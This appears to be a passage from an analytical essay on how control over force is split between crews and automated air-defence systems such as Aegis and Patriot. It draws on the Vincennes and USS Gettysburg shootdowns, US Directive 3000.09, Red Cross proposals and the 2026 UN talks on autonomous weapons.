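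The captain's order shows that a person chose to fire. It doesn't establish which engagement mode Aegis was in, because a crew may be able to fire by hand even in an automatic mode, as Patriot's could. In either case, a finer division of control would have helped little. The crew took the airliner for a fighter, which put it in the column where a careful designer would already leave the decision to a person. In the formula, *r* was zero, even though the ship's computer held the evidence that could have made it high.

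Bode and Watts, who campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, include Flight 655 among their four case studies. They argue that automation has moved air-defence operators from active control to passive supervision and left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". That is a fair description of a Patriot crew in 2003, but it fits the Vincennes less well, because the crew there were very active and built up the wrong picture themselves.

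In the second case, early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser was protecting the carrier after an attack by Houthi drones and missiles from Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's two crew members ejected before the cruiser's missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the ship targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

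No published account names the mode Aegis was in. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's summary, lists too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group as causes. The Navy blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions before releasing it, so it is unclear whether the mode mattered to the investigators. They did find that the captain decided to fire, and in a passage that Task & Purpose quotes, they judged this decision "neither reasonable nor prudent".

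The captain was relying on poor information. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the ship's combat centre changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators didn't know the IFF equipment was malfunctioning. The jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. According to TWZ, the data link that shares aircraft positions had also failed repeatedly, and the ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired so that a helicopter could land. The operators could have understood every engagement mode perfectly and still been wrong about the state of the system, because nobody had told them about the IFF fault.

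Yet there was evidence that could have saved the jets. The investigators judged the decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* (2025), an essay published on Station HYPO by Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, suggests what happened to some of that evidence. One operator had received a friendly reply from the jet before the radar cutback. When the radar found the jet again, somebody labelled it a hostile missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar signals but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer.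 If Eyer is right, two operators had better information than the captain, but it didn't reach him. These details are uncertain because Eyer wrote before the Navy released its investigation and relies on unnamed sources.

Eyer also writes that the ship's missile system automatically challenges a target before any shot and won't fire if it gets a valid friendly reply. The system was therefore supposed to be able to block a shot that people had approved. But this veto relied on IFF, and the people also relied on it in part, so one fault weakened both checks.

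The strike group uses command by negation, so the admiral, or the battle watch captain acting for the admiral, could also have vetoed the engagement. Air Force Times quotes the investigators' finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to break engage, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute. Somebody in one of the aircraft had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but a veto would still have had to come almost at once to save the second jet.

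Automatic engagement for missiles only would not have protected the first jet. The jet had been classified as a missile, so Aegis would have fired unless somebody stopped it. The captain's consent, whatever protection it offered, would no longer have been required. This is the case in which *q* equals *h*. Dividing control more finely by location might have protected the jet better. Jets coming in to land on a carrier follow a fairly predictable path, and a sector with its own rule could have required extra evidence before firing there, though this would have delayed the response to a real missile on the same path.

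Most of the measures the Navy has described since then concern the quality of the information and the people using it. Officials told TWZ that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF problem that also affected other ships, and had started 15 training initiatives. The corrections and the training could both raise *r* without changing any setting.

Designers could also tie the mode to whether the sensors are working, so that a missile label no longer permits automatic fire when IFF is faulty. That would have changed nothing by itself on Gettysburg, since the captain chose to fire anyway. It would also change the mode without an order from anyone on the watch. To be useful, the change would have to come with a plain warning that IFF was down and that the jets' failure to reply meant very little.

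## At what level do policy and law require human judgement?

Government policy and the laws of war call for human judgement about the use of force, so a navy can't decide how to divide control based only on its own estimate of the risks. Some of these rules apply to a whole weapon system, and others to one of its modes, a type of target or a single attack, so a crew can satisfy one rule but not another.

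### The US directive

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This requirement applies to the design of a weapon system. It doesn't oblige anyone to approve individual shots, and "appropriate" doesn't specify a fixed level of judgement. Officials who review a design before development must check that it allows for human judgement in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon. Planning comes before an attack, so judgement exercised hours earlier can count.

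The directive's definitions use a smaller unit, the target. A weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can step in. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Of the four modes, semi-automatic engagement is semi-autonomous, while supervised automatic and automatic engagement are autonomous.

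An operator may select one target or a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a general class of target doesn't qualify. If the operator picks out a flight of four hostile jets, all four are selected, and the machine may then choose when to fire at each. But activating a doctrine statement against all fast hostile tracks doesn't select any of them, however carefully the crew wrote it. If the statement lets the machine fire on its own, the ship is using an autonomous weapon system.

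Homing missiles that find their targets only after launch are a borderline case. The directive classes them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only targets an operator has selected. With such a missile, the crew can carry out the operator's selection by choosing the right place and time. A rule set also relies on place and time, but it may cover miles of sky for hours, and nobody has selected a target beforehand.

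### One automatic mode is enough

A system with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes generally needs the same senior approval as any other autonomous weapon. Three top officials must approve it before formal development, and three must do so again before the military fields it. An allocation table with one automatic cell out of thirty therefore needs the same review as a table with thirty. This is sensible, since the reviewers can't know which modes a crew will choose years later, but a designer who confines automatic fire to one class of track gets no lighter review.

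The exemption for defensive systems is much more specific. A system can skip the senior review if operators supervise it and it defends a crewed ship or a staffed base against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave too little time to respond or bring too many weapons at once. It must also target equipment rather than people. This is close to one cell of the allocation table, the engagement of incoming missiles in supervised automatic mode.

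Whether a system qualifies for the exemption depends on how the military uses it, and commanders may not go beyond the exemption without specific approval. For example, a destroyer's rule set that fires automatically at a salvo of missiles fits the exemption well. If the crew adds a rule that fires automatically at a lone, slow aircraft twenty minutes away, the attack hardly seems time-critical, so the new rule may take the ship outside the exemption even though the software is the same.

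A separate exemption covers supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Its wording doesn't require a time-critical or saturation attack, so an uncrewed boat could qualify for automatic defence against a slow threat when a crewed ship might not.

Exempt systems still need testing and a legal review. For other systems, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. A legislative provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory calls for the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration.

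### Switching functions on and off

The directive comes closest to addressing granularity in its rules for displays and controls. Operators must be able to see what they have to do and what the system will do. They also need "clear procedures" to activate and deactivate its functions. Separate switches for each function would meet this requirement, but so could one switch for all of them. The rule mainly guards against mode errors like the one in the order to ready Patriot's launchers.

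The testing rules may favour fewer settings. If a change made after a system's first operational tests creates a new "operating state", the Pentagon's testing director can require further tests of that state. Changes to how the system moves between states may require retesting the whole system. If every allocation table counts as a state, testers could manage three presets but not every combination of thirty cells that can be set independently. However, the directive defines a state only as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status, so testers could treat many tables as one state.

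Another provision requires the system to complete each engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Each shot must therefore stay within limits that a person intended, even if no one approves it individually.

### Has the directive changed?

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defense secretary, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. No public report of a new text seems to have appeared by late November, though the Pentagon may have issued the update without announcing it.

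The Pentagon had already approved new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report. According to the doctrine, systems in which a human initiates actions will give way to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". By the test of the idle operator, that is a move from semi-automatic to supervised automatic mode. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

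A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Patriot and Aegis have long had modes that do both autonomously. The statement can still be true if the official doesn't count their older, rule-based software as AI, but then it doesn't rule out autonomous engagements by air defence systems.

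The June memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines to mean that people can monitor a system and correct it when needed. A veto would satisfy that definition without anyone having to consent to a shot. The memorandum doesn't repeat the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgement, so it matters whether the update keeps that phrase.

CSIS proposes a larger unit, arguing that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under the 2023 directive, a system with no autonomous mode needs no senior review if the machine identifies every track and an operator consents to each shot. This is true even if the operator sees only the machine's labels and so has little chance of catching its mistakes. Treating the software as a weapon would give reviewers more reason to examine how the machine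 identifies tracks as well as the operator's consent.

### The Red Cross limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants outright bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and on those that directly target people, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In a position published in 2021, it called for restrictions on the design and use of all other autonomous weapons. These include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, so that people can exercise judgement about a specific attack.

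A crew could write most of these limits into a doctrine statement. The settings here are invented:

| What the Red Cross would limit | How a ship's rule might do it |
|---|---|
| Type of target | Fire automatically only at missiles |
| Duration | Switch the rule off after one hour |
| Area | Fire only within 5 nautical miles |
| Scale | Launch at most four interceptors, then ask again |
| Situation | Switch the rule off when civilian aircraft are near |

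The Red Cross also wants people to supervise the weapon effectively and be able to step in and switch it off in time. Together, these limits divide control more finely than the allocation table does, because they cover time, place and number as well as the type of target.

The value of limiting duration and area is easy to estimate. If friendly aircraft are spread evenly and fly straight, the number that cross a circle around the ship is

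N = 2RvρT

where *R* is the radius of the circle, *v* the aircraft's speed, *ρ* the number of aircraft per square nautical mile and *T* the time the rule is active. With one aircraft per 2,400 square nautical miles, flying at 480 knots, four cross a 10-mile circle every hour. If the machine labels one in 1,000 as a missile and nobody vetoes the shot:

| Rule | Friendly aircraft in range | Friendly aircraft attacked |
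|---|---|---|
| Six hours, 10 nautical miles | 24 | 0.024, or one in about 42 evenings |
| One hour, 10 nautical miles | 4 | 0.004, or one in 250 evenings |
| One hour, 5 nautical miles | 2 | 0.002, or one in 500 evenings |

The risk falls to a twelfth without any improvement in the machine. But in the other five hours, the system can't engage an incoming missile until a person acts. A supersonic missile covers the last 5 nautical miles in ten seconds, which probably rules out a second shot. A limit on duration works best when the crew has some idea of when an attack might come.

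The limit on situations of use is the hardest for a warship to accept. The Red Cross gives the example of using a weapon only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Applied strictly, this would often rule out automatic defence in the Persian Gulf, where airliners are common and two missiles nearly sank USS Stark. A rule that blocks automatic fire only when an airliner is close to the line of fire would be easier to accept, but it would work only if the ship correctly identified the airliner.

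### The UN talks

The Red Cross proposals are not law. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that, before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

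The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The Red Cross pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution approved the month before in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

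The conference's Swiss chair expects the work to help determine which autonomous weapons to ban and which to permit under regulation, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Regulation probably matters more than a ban for ships that already carry supervised automatic defences. A ban would apply to a whole kind of weapon or target, while regulation could limit which modes a crew may use, where and for how long.

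Existing law applies to autonomous weapons as to any others. The parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. These duties concern attacks, but it isn't obvious what counts as one attack when a ship's crew activates a rule set at six in the evening and the ship fires three missiles under it at midnight. If the attack begins with activation, the commander can weigh the danger to civilians once, for every launch the rules might trigger. If each launch is a separate attack, a judgement made at six has to cover the circumstances of all three launches before anyone has seen them.

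### Is advance judgement a form of control?

Many campaigners and governments want "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Bode and Watts argue that air defence has already weakened this idea, because states have spent decades giving operators less to do while still describing them as in control. They worry that this practice has quietly become the standard for what is acceptable. Activating a rule set doesn't meet their test, which requires the operator to understand and question a particular decision to fire.

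Defenders of supervised automatic weapons reply that people exercise control by writing the rules, choosing the settings and deciding when to activate the weapons. The directive's reference to planning is compatible with this view. The argument is strong for defence against fast missiles, where an operator required to consent at the last moment could end up pressing a button with hardly any judgement.

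But a judgement about a class of targets does not settle whether a particular object belongs to that class. Anews notes that the person who operates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The commander at six can decide that the ship should fire at anything that looks like an incoming missile, but the machine determines at midnight whether a particular track fits that description.

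The two positions imply different responsibilities for the commander who activates the rules. If advance judgement counts as control, activating the rules is the decision to use force, and the commander must answer for any track they could foreseeably match, even under a rule another officer wrote. A commander who claims control at six cannot consistently blame the operator for failing to veto a mistaken shot at midnight.

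Bode and Watts argue that activation only prepares for that decision, which somebody on watch at midnight must be able to make. The commander should therefore keep the system in semi-automatic mode for the lone aircraft 60 miles away. When a supersonic missile is 20 seconds from impact, people may be unable to question the machine's choice in any mode. A commander who accepts this view might still use automatic fire to save the ship, but shouldn't say that the operator watching the screen has meaningful control over that fire.

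The directive requires appropriate care from those who authorise, direct and operate a weapon, so both the commander and the midnight watch have duties, but it doesn't specify how to divide the required human judgement between them.

Advance judgement seems a reasonable form of control as long as the facts behind it still hold. Suppose a commander sets rules that rely on three facts: no friendly jets are due, the ship's identification equipment works, and the airliners are keeping to their airways. If each has a 2% chance of changing in any hour, independently of the others, the probability that all three still hold is 0.98³, or 94%, after one hour and 0.98¹⁸, or 70%, after six. There is then a 30% chance that at least one of the facts behind the rules is no longer true.

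A commander can reduce that risk by writing down the facts along with the rules, setting an expiry time, and assigning someone on watch to switch the rules off if a fact changes. Each new watch could check the listed facts before renewing the rules. Doing this in the evening takes a few minutes and uses no time during the attack.
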